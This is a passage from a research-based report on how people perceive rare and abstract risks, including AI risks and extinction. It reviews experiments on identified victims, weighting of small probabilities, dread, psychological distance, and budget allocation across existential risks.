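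### From donations to politics

Many of these experiments asked people to imagine giving money. Bekkers (2026), in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*, points out that hypothetical choices cost participants nothing and help nobody, so they may exaggerate generosity. They are still useful for comparing reactions to different appeals, since any exaggeration may apply to each appeal. The lack of real money also cannot explain why the replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment failed, because the original was hypothetical too.

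Charitable giving differs from politics even when the donations are real. Donors give their own money and can stop at any time, while a law binds everyone and spends other people's taxes. A private gift also doesn't show how journalists, campaigners and officials react to one another. An identified victim could fail to move the average donor but still become a campaign's spokesperson or a newspaper's front-page story.

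A few experiments measured outcomes closer to policy. Jenni and Loewenstein asked about government priorities and found no benefit from describing the victim. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, measured support for policies, among other outcomes, and found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

Blame may be a more promising link to politics. Jenni and Loewenstein asked airport visitors to imagine running a hospital with a tight budget. Some imagined refusing an expensive treatment that had a 0.1% chance of saving a poisoned child. Others imagined refusing to screen all local children for lead, with a 0.1% chance that any child would be exposed to a fatal level. In both versions, a child died. People felt about 0.8 points more responsible, on a seven-point scale, for the child who had been in their hospital. The two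 situations differ in many ways, but a minister faces a similar contrast between turning down a known patient and leaving a prevention programme out of the budget. Laws named after victims and the bills that followed deaths linked to chatbots fit this account, although organised campaigns could also explain them.

Whether decision-makers consider issues one at a time or together could also matter. *The Compassion Fade Effect* (Meier, 2025) reports that earlier laboratory studies suggest donors give more to small groups when they see a single appeal but prefer larger groups when they compare several. If officials behave similarly, a committee that compares Hazards A and B side by side should treat B more fairly than one that takes up each issue as it appears in the news.

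### Insensitivity to scale

People can care about statistical victims and still respond weakly to how many there are. This insensitivity to scale differs from "compassion fade", the idea that people help less as the number of victims grows. The replication with American participants found no compassion fade, but eight children attracted no more money than one, even though a donation would have done eight times as much good. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, propose that identifying victims and changing their number affect donors through different mental processes. So insensitivity to scale could be real even if the identified victim effect is not.

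The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the phrase "psychic numbing" for the way people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the size of a tragedy. The tenth death adds less to people's distress than the first, and the ten-thousandth adds almost nothing. If distress rose with the square root of the number of deaths, for example, a disaster that killed 10,000 people would feel only 100 times as bad as one that killed a single person.

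The same assumption would distort the comparison between Hazards A and B. A's ten deaths a year would have a weight of about 3.2, the square root of 10. B would have a weight of 100 in a year when it struck, but it has a 0.1% chance of striking, so its expected weight would be 0.1. Someone who felt this way would give A about 32 times as much weight as B, even if they understood the probability perfectly. The square root is only an example, but any curve that flattens as deaths increase would give B less weight than A.

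*Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, describes a well-known experiment that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues published in 1997. People preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 at risk (41%) to saving 4,500 out of 250,000 (under 2%). Ziano and colleagues also tried to replicate the work, and later researchers cite their results as a reason for caution about the original finding.

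Donations may exaggerate people's insensitivity to scale. Someone who would give $5 to save one child can't give $50,000 to save 10,000, so donors have to stop responding to scale at some point. Governments have far more room to spend in proportion to the harm. Asking the question differently may also help. Moche and colleagues found that people became more sensitive to the number in need if they said how much they would give to help one person before saying how much they would give to help the whole group.

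### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only extinction would also prevent future generations from existing.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber put a similar question to 2,507 people in Britain and the United States in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). In their scenario, the near-extinction catastrophe killed 80% of humanity. Participants generally thought extinction was the worst outcome and that humanity should prevent it. But when asked which difference was greater, only about a quarter chose the difference between losing 80% and losing everyone.

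That answer need not reflect insensitivity to scale. The first 80% contains four times as many people as the last 20%, so anyone who counts only immediate deaths should agree with the majority. Most participants did not consider the future. When the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, about half judged the step to extinction to be the greater one. About three-quarters did when told that the survivors of the smaller catastrophe would go on to build a utopia.

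Philosophers disagree about how much the loss of future generations matters, so the majority were not necessarily mistaken. But the experiment suggests that appeals to existential risk may have limited effect unless they draw attention to the future that would be lost. Without that, people may agree that governments should prevent extinction but give it little priority over other enormous disasters.

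### Stories about AI risks

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues showed 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia one short story each, on subjects such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

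Concern rose after every story, and slightly more after those about individuals. The coefficient for the statistical version, relative to the individual one, was −.06 (p = .016). Ward and colleagues do not give the length of their scale in the post, but on a scale from 1 to 5, a gap of 0.06 points would be 1.5% of the range.

They attribute the difference to vividness. Participants rated the individual stories as more vivid, and once the analysis accounted for those ratings, the remaining difference in concern was no longer significant. A caption in their post gives the opposite result, that the individual stories were less vivid. The caption is probably wrong, because the analysis found that the statistical version reduced concern through its effect on vividness, which makes sense if the statistical stories were less vivid and more vivid stories raised concern. The team has posted the data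 online, so readers could check which is correct.

Even with the caption corrected, the analysis can't establish that vividness caused the difference. The researchers varied the type of victim but only measured vividness, so people may have rated a story more vivid because they found it worrying. Concern after one story also doesn't show that the issue is salient to people, let alone that they would support a law. A reader of *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* objected that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also come to understand something true, and the person who replied conceded that the outcome measure was imprecise.

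The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future; the others drew on news reports. This suggests that a story about one victim can worry people even if the danger hasn't killed anyone yet, although a nerve agent is frightening for other reasons too. The result is weaker evidence about extinction. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* doubted that it would carry over to existential risks, because describing them too specifically seems to backfire.

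## How people treat small probabilities

To compare Hazards A and B fairly, people must also give the right weight to a probability of 0.1%. Some psychologists have found that people exaggerate small probabilities, and others have found that people ignore them. Both findings can be right, because people differ and their reactions depend on how they learn about a risk and how it makes them feel.

### Overweighting a stated probability

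The evidence for exaggeration comes mainly from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It describes how people choose between gambles when they know the odds. According to the theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which can differ from the probability they believe the outcome has. For example, someone may accept that a loss has a 1% chance and still choose as if the chance were 4%.

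Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these weights from the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with sure gains and losses. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a certain loss of $14, although the expected loss is only $4. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where *p* is the stated probability, *w(p)* is its weight and *g* controls how far the two diverge. If *g* were 1, weights would equal probabilities. The median estimate for losses was 0.69.

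For Hazard B, *p* is 0.001. Raising *p* to the power 0.69 gives a numerator of 0.00851, and the denominator is 1.0114. The weight is therefore about 0.0084, roughly eight times the true probability.

Whether that is enough to put B ahead of A depends on how distress grows with the number of deaths. If it grows with the square root of deaths, as in the earlier example of psychic numbing, B's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.84 but stays well below A's 3.2. Tversky and Kahneman found a much straighter curve for money, with losses raised to the power 0.88. If that curve applied to deaths, B's weight would be about 28 and A's about 7.6.

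The figure of eight is also an extrapolation, because the lowest probability in the experiment was 1%, ten times B's probability. Tversky and Kahneman describe their formula as a reasonably good fit only between 5% and 95%.

### Learning from experience

Voters rarely see the odds of a disaster written down, but they know what has happened during their own lives. People who learn about a risk from experience tend to give small probabilities too little weight.

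In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of options. Half read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money.

In one problem, which resembled a decision about insurance, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the small certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

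Small samples explain much of this. Students drew a median of 15 times per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did. Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

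Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and Hazard B is far rarer than anything they tested. About 95% of people would live through fifty years without seeing it strike. Someone who saw it once in that time and relied on that record would put the yearly chance at 2%, twenty times too high. A population that learned only from experience would therefore ignore Hazard B for generations and then overreact when it struck.

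Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that people underweight these events because they see them too seldom, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that small samples are only part of the explanation. If Fox and Hadar are right, telling people the true probability should largely solve the problem. But it may not be enough, as Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, cite several experiments in which people who had been given the odds began to ignore them in favour of their own experience.

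### Paying nothing or far too much

People who face the same stated odds can react in opposite ways. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked people to bid real money for insurance against losing $4. For most probabilities, from 90% downwards, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1%, the bids split into two clusters, with some people offering nothing and others far more than the expected loss. The same split appeared when the loss was $40, and it persisted through 50 rounds.

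An average can hide a split like this. Suppose six people in ten give Hazard B no weight and the other four give it 21 times the weight it deserves. The average weight is then 8.4 times what it should be, the same as the formula's figure for B. A politician who needs a majority would find little demand for action, but a campaign that needs only a few thousand committed supporters might do well.

Other insurance experiments also suggest that many people stop caring about a risk below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. This is what we would expect if people gave priority to Hazard A. One explanation is that they refuse to protect themselves against anything below a certain probability. Another is that each additional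 dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so a large loss would seem less bad than its size implies.

Ignoring a small risk can be reasonable. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) assume that people weigh risks correctly but have to spend time or money to find out how likely a rare event is. If the search doesn't seem worth the time or money, they don't start it and never buy the insurance, even at a good price. A legislator deciding whether to spend a week learning about an obscure hazard faces much the same calculation.

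Many people go uninsured in real life too. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency estimated that only 17% of the residents most affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance. Some of the others may have expected federal aid, so the figure doesn't show that they all thought a flood impossible.

### Probability neglect

In prospect theory, the weight of a loss depends on its probability, not on the kind of loss. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the kind matters a great deal, because when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people react to how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is.

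His main evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), which asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports that the median offer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. It also reports that when the penalty was losing $20 instead, people offered about 18 times as much to avoid the 99% chance as the 1% chance.

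The answers about shocks don't fit a fixed dollar value multiplied by the probability of a shock. By that calculation, an offer of $7 to escape a 1% chance implies that avoiding a certain shock is worth $700, yet people facing a 99% chance offered only $10. However, each person saw only one probability. Anyone asked about both would probably have noticed that 99% was much worse, so the experiment may be better evidence about hazards that people consider in isolation than about hazards they compare.

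Sunstein and Zeckhauser also asked Harvard law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was cancer, while others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The table shows the median answers.

| Risk removed | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $25 | $200 |

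Students offered four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large when the description was plain, but they offered less to remove the larger risk than the smaller one when it was vivid. The medians at the University of Chicago were identical. The samples were very small (one Harvard group had only 13 students), so chance could have produced much of the pattern.

Sunstein writes that large differences in likelihood often matter to people, but less than they should, and that people pay more attention to them when they can see what a precaution costs. He is mostly concerned with overreaction, since voters who are frightened of an unlikely danger will demand laws against it. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) applies this to terrorism. But Sunstein also notes that neglecting probability can lead people to treat a real risk as if it did not exist. People could make either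 error with hazard B. They may dismiss it if it arouses no feeling, and if a campaign succeeds in frightening them, they may demand as much protection against a one-in-a-million hazard as against B.

### Looking further ahead

If a hazard has a 0.1% chance of striking each year, the risk may seem too small to get people's attention. The chance that it strikes at least once in fifty years is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%. People may take this figure more seriously, even though it describes the same hazard.

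Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to protect themselves against a simulated yearly risk of 1% when they see the risk over a longer period. In the first of six online experiments, participants had $95 and could either pay $0.45 for protection or take a 1% chance of losing $45. Some saw the risk as 1% per round and others as a 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds. The 30-round figure raised the share choosing protection by 12 percentage points. In two experiments framed as decisions about flood insurance, the longer period raised the share by 15 and 13 points. All participants knew their choices might affect their pay, but only about one in a hundred was paid that way.

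The effect generally lasted through 15 rounds in which people saw whether a loss had occurred, even though experience can easily lead people to disregard stated odds. It was weaker among residents of flood-prone counties, at 6 points, perhaps because 72% of them bought insurance even when shown the yearly figure. Among them, it also disappeared in the round after a simulated flood.

Another experiment, with 1,081 people, compared several horizons. The table shows the share who bought insurance in the first round.

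| Horizon | Chance of at least one flood | Bought insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 56% |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 70% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 72% |
| 30 years | 26% | 73% |
| 200 years | 87% | 72% |

Almost all the gain came from moving from 1% to 4.9%, which is also B's chance over fifty years. This fits the idea of a threshold. But in the last of the six experiments, people responded less to the size of a probability when it covered a longer period, so 4.9% over fifty years may worry them less than 4.9% over five.

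It is less clear whether the longer view improves people's decisions. Participants paid for insurance one year at a time, so those who saw only the 30-year figure were comparing one year's premium with thirty years of risk. When the premium rose from a fair price to almost three times the expected loss, fewer people bought insurance, but the longer horizon increased purchases by about as much as before. It therefore does more than correct a mistake, because it also leads people to buy overpriced insurance. Showing people both figures would be more honest. When residents of flood-prone counties saw both, slightly more bought insurance than with the yearly figure alone and slightly fewer than with the 30-year figure alone, but the differences were too small to be reliable.

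Giving people a cumulative figure can also make them less concerned. Just before Thanksgiving in 2020, Fansher and colleagues told people that if 4% of a community had COVID-19, there was a 40% chance that someone at a dinner for ten would be infected. (Adding ten risks of 4% gives 40%, but the correct figure is about 34% if the guests' infections are independent.) Among people who planned to eat with others, those who saw only a bar chart raised their estimate of the risk but became less concerned about it. Those who read a patient's story were more concerned than the chart group. Those who saw the figure explained step by step also seemed more concerned than the chart group, but the evidence for this was weaker. About four weeks later, the groups did not differ significantly in concern or in holiday plans.

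For governments, the fifty-year figure has another weakness, since B is still very unlikely to strike before the next election.

### When nobody knows the probability

All these calculations need an agreed probability, and many abstract risks don't have one. Suppose a disaster would kill 10,000 people, and some experts put its yearly chance at 1% while others put it at one in a million. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year by the first estimate and 0.01 by the second.

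A minister who gives the pessimists only a 10% chance of being right should still expect about ten deaths a year (0.1 × 100), as many as Hazard A causes. When estimates differ this widely, the expected harm comes almost entirely from the higher one, even if it is probably wrong. The minister may be tempted to wait until the experts agree, or to side with the more reassuring group, but either choice could leave a risk as large as Hazard A unaddressed.

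Anyone can draw attention to a hazard by inflating the estimate of its risk, so a minister has to judge how much trust each estimate deserves. That may be as hard as estimating the risk. Sunstein suggests that when people can't assign probabilities at all, they might do well to focus on the worst case. But that rule is little help in choosing between hazards that could all be catastrophic.

Vague odds can make people more cautious. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an insurance experiment with large sums at stake and very small probabilities, some exact and others ambiguous. In both cases, many people refused to pay anything for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people refused and the rest offered more.

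This counts against the idea that uncertainty alone explains why governments neglect abstract risks, though the participants had no reason to doubt that the loss could happen. In politics, disagreement among experts can lead people to think there is no danger, and it gives opponents of regulation a low estimate to quote. It also makes the truth harder to find out, which, according to Kunreuther and Pauly, leads more people to ignore the risk.

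### Dividing a budget among existential risks

Governments also have to choose between hazards. For ordinary risks, a sensible aim is to reduce the total expected harm. For existential risks, surviving one is of little use if another destroys humanity, so the aim is to maximise the chance of surviving all of them. If the risks are independent, that chance is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

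*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out the best policy for a simple version of this problem and compares it with what people do. Each participant imagined running an organisation with $100 million to divide among three unnamed risks. For each risk, they saw the chance of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that chance. Half the money would achieve half the reduction.

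The best policy depends on a ratio for each risk, the chance of surviving it divided by the improvement the whole budget would buy. Money should go to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending on a risk raises its ratio, and once it matches the next lowest, the remaining money should go to both so that their ratios rise together.

For example, suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving risk X, 40% for Y and 80% for Z. Spending the whole $100 million budget on one risk would add 40 percentage points for X, 40 for Y or 10 for Z. Dividing each survival chance by its potential gain gives ratios of 0.5, 1 and 8. The first $50 million should go to X, which has the lowest ratio. This raises X's survival chance to 40% and its ratio to 1, the same as Y's. X and Y should then get $25 million each, and Z nothing. The chance of surviving all three risks is then 50% × 50% × 80%, or 20%, compared with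 about 15% if the money were divided equally.

X gets three times as much money as Y, even though a dollar adds the same number of percentage points to either. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%).

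In the first experiment, 783 Americans each solved six problems from a set of 120. They rightly gave more money to risks that money could reduce more, but they divided it too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model to the choices. A weight of 3.63 on the chance of survival came close to the best policy, but people's choices matched a weight of 0.97. The weights on how much the money could achieve were much closer, at 2.98 for the best policy and 2.39 for people's choices.

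Presenting the problems differently did not help, and people made much the same choices as before. One group of 797 people saw the chances of survival instead of the chances of disaster. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each survival chance, which gave them the information they needed to rank the risks. The extra number seemed to confuse people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a test question, compared with about 34% in the other versions.

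Neglecting survival chances matters much only if some of the threats are very likely to destroy humanity. When risks are small, such as two hazards with survival chances of 99.9% and 99%, dividing by one or the other hardly changes the ratio, and the best policy is close to funding whatever reduces risk most per dollar. Spreading money evenly may also be sensible outside the experiment, because the first million spent on a neglected danger often achieves more than the hundredth million.

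The participants were members of the public, and officials might do better. Elga and colleagues suggest letting decision-makers choose between complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk that would remain, so that nobody has to compare the hazards one by one. They did not test this, and it would be a large change for legislatures that usually hold a separate hearing on each hazard.

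## Dread, sentiment and psychological distance

In the 1970s, a group of psychologists in Oregon began studying what people consider besides probabilities and deaths when they judge hazards. If nothing else mattered, Hazards A and B would worry people equally once they knew the figures. The psychologists found that a rare catastrophe can frighten people more than a steady toll of deaths and make them more supportive of regulation, which complicates the idea that people are indifferent to abstract risks.

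### What lay people mean by risk

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the founding study in 1978. They asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. *Rating the Risks* describes similar work that also included students, members of a local club and professional risk experts. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the least risky item.

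The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 activities, while the experts judged it much less risky. The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, but lay people's scores followed it only moderately. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, lay people who are asked for annual deaths give figures somewhat like the technical estimates, so ignorance of the death tolls was not the main reason for the difference. Lay people mean something more than annual deaths when they call an activity risky.

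When people call something risky, they are partly thinking of the worst case. When researchers asked how many people nuclear power would kill in a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents gave a figure above 10,000, and more than a quarter said at least 100,000. An official study at the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. These respondents therefore pictured nuclear power as something like Hazard B, and many of them ranked it as riskier than handguns and cars.

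### Dread and unfamiliarity

Participants also rated each hazard on nine seven-point scales. Six measured whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether skill can avert it and how new it is. The other three measured whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people dread it at gut level and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

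Many of these ratings were correlated. Hazards that people considered voluntary, for example, also tended to seem controllable and well understood. Slovic and his colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that summarizes correlated ratings with a few underlying scores, and found that two were enough: dread and unfamiliarity. Hazards score high on dread if they seem catastrophic, fatal and, in most versions of the study, uncontrollable. They score high on unfamiliarity if they seem new and poorly understood, with delayed effects. Nuclear power scored extremely high on both.

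"Dread" is a slightly misleading name, since only one of the nine scales measures a gut reaction. Someone could give a hazard a high dread score by calmly judging that it would kill many people and that nobody could stop it.

Dread was also the better predictor of what people wanted from government. Slovic and colleagues report that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the more they favoured strict regulation. They suspected that unfamiliarity matters most after an accident, because people treat a mishap with a poorly understood technology as a sign of worse to come. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, yet it changed the structure of the whole nuclear industry.

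This evidence suggests that Hazard B should attract more demand for regulation than Hazard A, because killing 10,000 people at once raises a hazard's dread score. But participants answered separate questions about each hazard on a list, so their answers measure concern and policy support, not salience.

The link to regulation may also be less stable than the two factors. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants ranked the risks in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.83 with the original), and the same two factors appeared. But in 1978 people wanted larger reductions in the risks they considered greater, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two halves of the sample. In 2013 these correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant. For example, the 2013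 participants ranked handguns as the riskiest item but considered the current level of risk from them about right.

Some of the 2013 figures are hard to believe. On average, participants wanted skiing to be seven to twelve times safer but were roughly content with the risk from smoking. A few extreme answers or a mix-up in the data could have produced these averages, so the lack of a correlation is only weak evidence against the original finding.

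The newer study also suggests that, at a given level of dread, unfamiliarity can make a hazard seem less risky. These ratings can change over time. By 2013, nuclear power had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards for unfamiliarity, though people still dreaded it.

### The affect heuristic

Dread is a reaction to a danger, but people also have feelings about the technology that creates it. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson proposed in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000) that people use their overall feeling about a technology as a shortcut for judging its risks and benefits. Those who like it judge its benefits to be high and its risks to be low, and those who dislike it do the reverse. But risk and benefit can both be high, as with a powerful drug that is very useful and very dangerous.

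Researchers tested in two ways whether people rely on feeling when they judge risks and benefits. First, they had some students judge technologies under time pressure, which should make people rely less on analysis and more on feeling. The tendency to rate more beneficial technologies as less risky grew stronger. They then told other students only about a technology's risks or only about its benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had large benefits, for example, tended to lower their estimate of its risk, although they had learned nothing about its safety.

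The second result could have an explanation other than feeling, since a reader might reasonably assume that nobody would keep using a technology that was both dangerous and useless. The effect of time pressure is harder to explain that way.

The pattern is common but not universal. Neither the 1978 study nor its replication found any relation between perceived risk and benefit across the 30 hazards, although in the replication different people rated risk and benefit, which would hide a mental shortcut linking the two in one person's judgments. Slovic and colleagues also describe work by Tiemann and Tiemann that sorted people into four types. Only the "polarized" type saw beneficial activities as safe and vice versa. Another type saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial.

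Where people do use the shortcut, a warning about a popular technology has to overcome their liking for it. People don't like hazards such as earthquakes and asteroids, so something else must explain why these get little attention.

### Strong dislike and low priority

Sentiment varies in intensity as well as in direction, and few people would protest against a product they merely consider pointless. Participants in 2013, for example, gave food colouring one of the lowest scores for benefit, but rated it only 2.1 out of 7 on the gut-dread scale, compared with 5.3 for nuclear power.

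Salience is separate from both because it depends on everything else a person cares about. In Wlezien's model, a voter might start with a product of 2.0 for the economy and 0.3 for some disliked technology. If a scandal doubles the technology's product to 0.6, the voter feels much worse about it but still names the economy as the most important problem, so Gallup's figures would not change.

People can act on their dislike of a technology without turning to government. Someone who distrusts it can refuse to buy it, and may then feel that the matter is settled. Intense feelings can also be brief, like the fear of nuclear war in Fiske's review.

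### Negativity in the news

Journalists could turn negative feeling into salience if bad news reliably attracted more attention than good news, and there is decent evidence that it attracts somewhat more. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same story. Across about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks, they found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, so a headline that would have drawn 1,000 clicks would draw about 1,023.

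That advantage is small, and it did not extend to every negative emotion. Words expressing sadness raised the click rate, but words expressing fear lowered it, which suggests that frightening people may be a poor way to publicise a danger. The experiments compared headlines for the same story, so they can't show whether readers would choose a grim article about pandemics over a cheerful one about football.

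Soroka, Fournier and Nir measured bodily responses to television news in 17 countries for a 2019 paper. On average, negative reports aroused viewers more than positive ones, but many individuals showed no such difference.

Stories may become more negative as people retell them. In one experiment, researchers gave people balanced information and had each person pass a message on to the next. The messages became more negative the further they travelled, especially on topics that people dread. This effect could draw attention to a catastrophic risk, but only once people are already talking about it.

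### Psychological distance

Many campaigners blame inaction on psychological distance. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman describe four ways an event can be distant: it may lie far in the future, happen far away, affect people unlike oneself or be unlikely to happen. They call the last hypotheticality. Their theory holds that people think about distant events more abstractly, and campaigners infer that people also care less about such events.

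Hazard B could strike tomorrow, in the voter's own town. For most people it is distant only in being hypothetical.

In surveys about AI and work, people more often expect major effects on others than on themselves. Communications of the ACM cites a Pew survey of 11,004 American adults in which 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Wishful thinking may explain some of the gap, but both answers could be correct, since some respondents will have retired by then and a technology can transform work in general without affecting every job.

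Researchers have tested whether distance leads to inaction mainly by studying climate change. In *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (2012), Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon surveyed a representative sample of the British public. People who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. That fits the theory, but the concern could have come first, since worried people have more reason to read about floods nearby. Contrary to the theory, people who expected serious effects in developing countries were more prepared to act, even though those effects would fall on distant strangers.

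Experiments are better at showing cause and effect. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven brief interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance increased belief in climate change the most, but only by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation, which may itself make the future feel closer, increased support for climate policies the most, by 2.6%. None of the interventions increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

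There may be little psychological distance left to reduce. Van Valkengoed, Perlaviciute and Steg argued in a 2023 review that most people already see climate change as happening now and in their own region. If so, distance is unlikely to be the main reason it ranks low among public priorities. The wording experiments by Yeager and colleagues also suggest that many Americans already had the issue in mind.

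Psychological distance might matter more for a risk that is still hypothetical than for climate change, since few people doubt that weather exists, but the climate experiments can't settle this.

### Extinction warnings and the fear of death

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, argues in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people are very prone to denial about their own deaths, and that this keeps them from believing in existential risks or acting on them.

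Terror management theory draws on the anthropologist Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death* (1973). According to the theory, awareness of death causes anxiety. At first, people defend against it by pushing the thought away or telling themselves that they are not vulnerable. Once the thought has left their conscious attention, they cling more tightly to their nation, religion or culture, which offers symbolic immortality because it will outlast them.

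An extinction warning would seem to defeat both defences, because it implies that people may die and that no nation or culture will be left to remember them. People should therefore have an unusually strong motive to reject it.

In a typical experiment, participants write about their own death or about something merely unpleasant, such as toothache, and then judge essays that praise or criticise their country. The theory predicts that thinking about death will make them favour the patriotic essay. A 2010 review of several hundred such experiments estimated the average effect at *d* = 0.82, more than twice the average effect of vividness on attitudes.

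*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022) reports two preregistered attempts to reproduce these effects, one with 101 students in Norway and one with 784 Americans online. Writing about death did not make either group more patriotic or more generous, and it did not make the students in Norway more supportive of democratic values. The American sample was over 17 times the size of a typical one in this field, so the study should easily have detected an effect as large as 0.82.

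In a larger project, Many Labs 4, 17 laboratories repeated a classic experiment from 1994, some with advice from the original researchers. The project found no effect among the 1,550 participants left after exclusions, with or without the advice. Supporters of the theory objected that some laboratories had recruited too few people and should not have been included.

These failures undermine the claim that reminders of death make people defend their culture. They do not directly test the claim PauseAI relies on, that people push away unwelcome thoughts, but that claim has little evidence of its own here. There are also simpler reasons to doubt an extinction warning. As PauseAI's own article points out, many people have predicted the end of the world and all have been wrong so far, so someone can reject the next prediction on those grounds without being afraid.

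Nor do people refuse to consider the subject, as the experiments by Schubert and colleagues showed.

### How the public and experts rate AI

*Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), in the journal *AI & Society*, compares the views of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them from Germany and the Netherlands. Both groups judged 71 short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years. An earlier version of the paper was public in December 2024, so the answers predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

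The table shows average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100. A negative likelihood score means people leaned towards thinking it would not happen.

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 |
| determines warfare | 24 | 40 | 66 | 72 |
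| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| drives cars independently | 69 | 60 | 36 | −11 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 79 | 21 | 5 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 13 | 25 | 35 | 19 |

On average, the public saw more risk than the experts did, much as lay people did with nuclear power in the 1970s. But the experts worried more than the public about crime and warfare. They were least worried about machines that do a useful job, such as driving.

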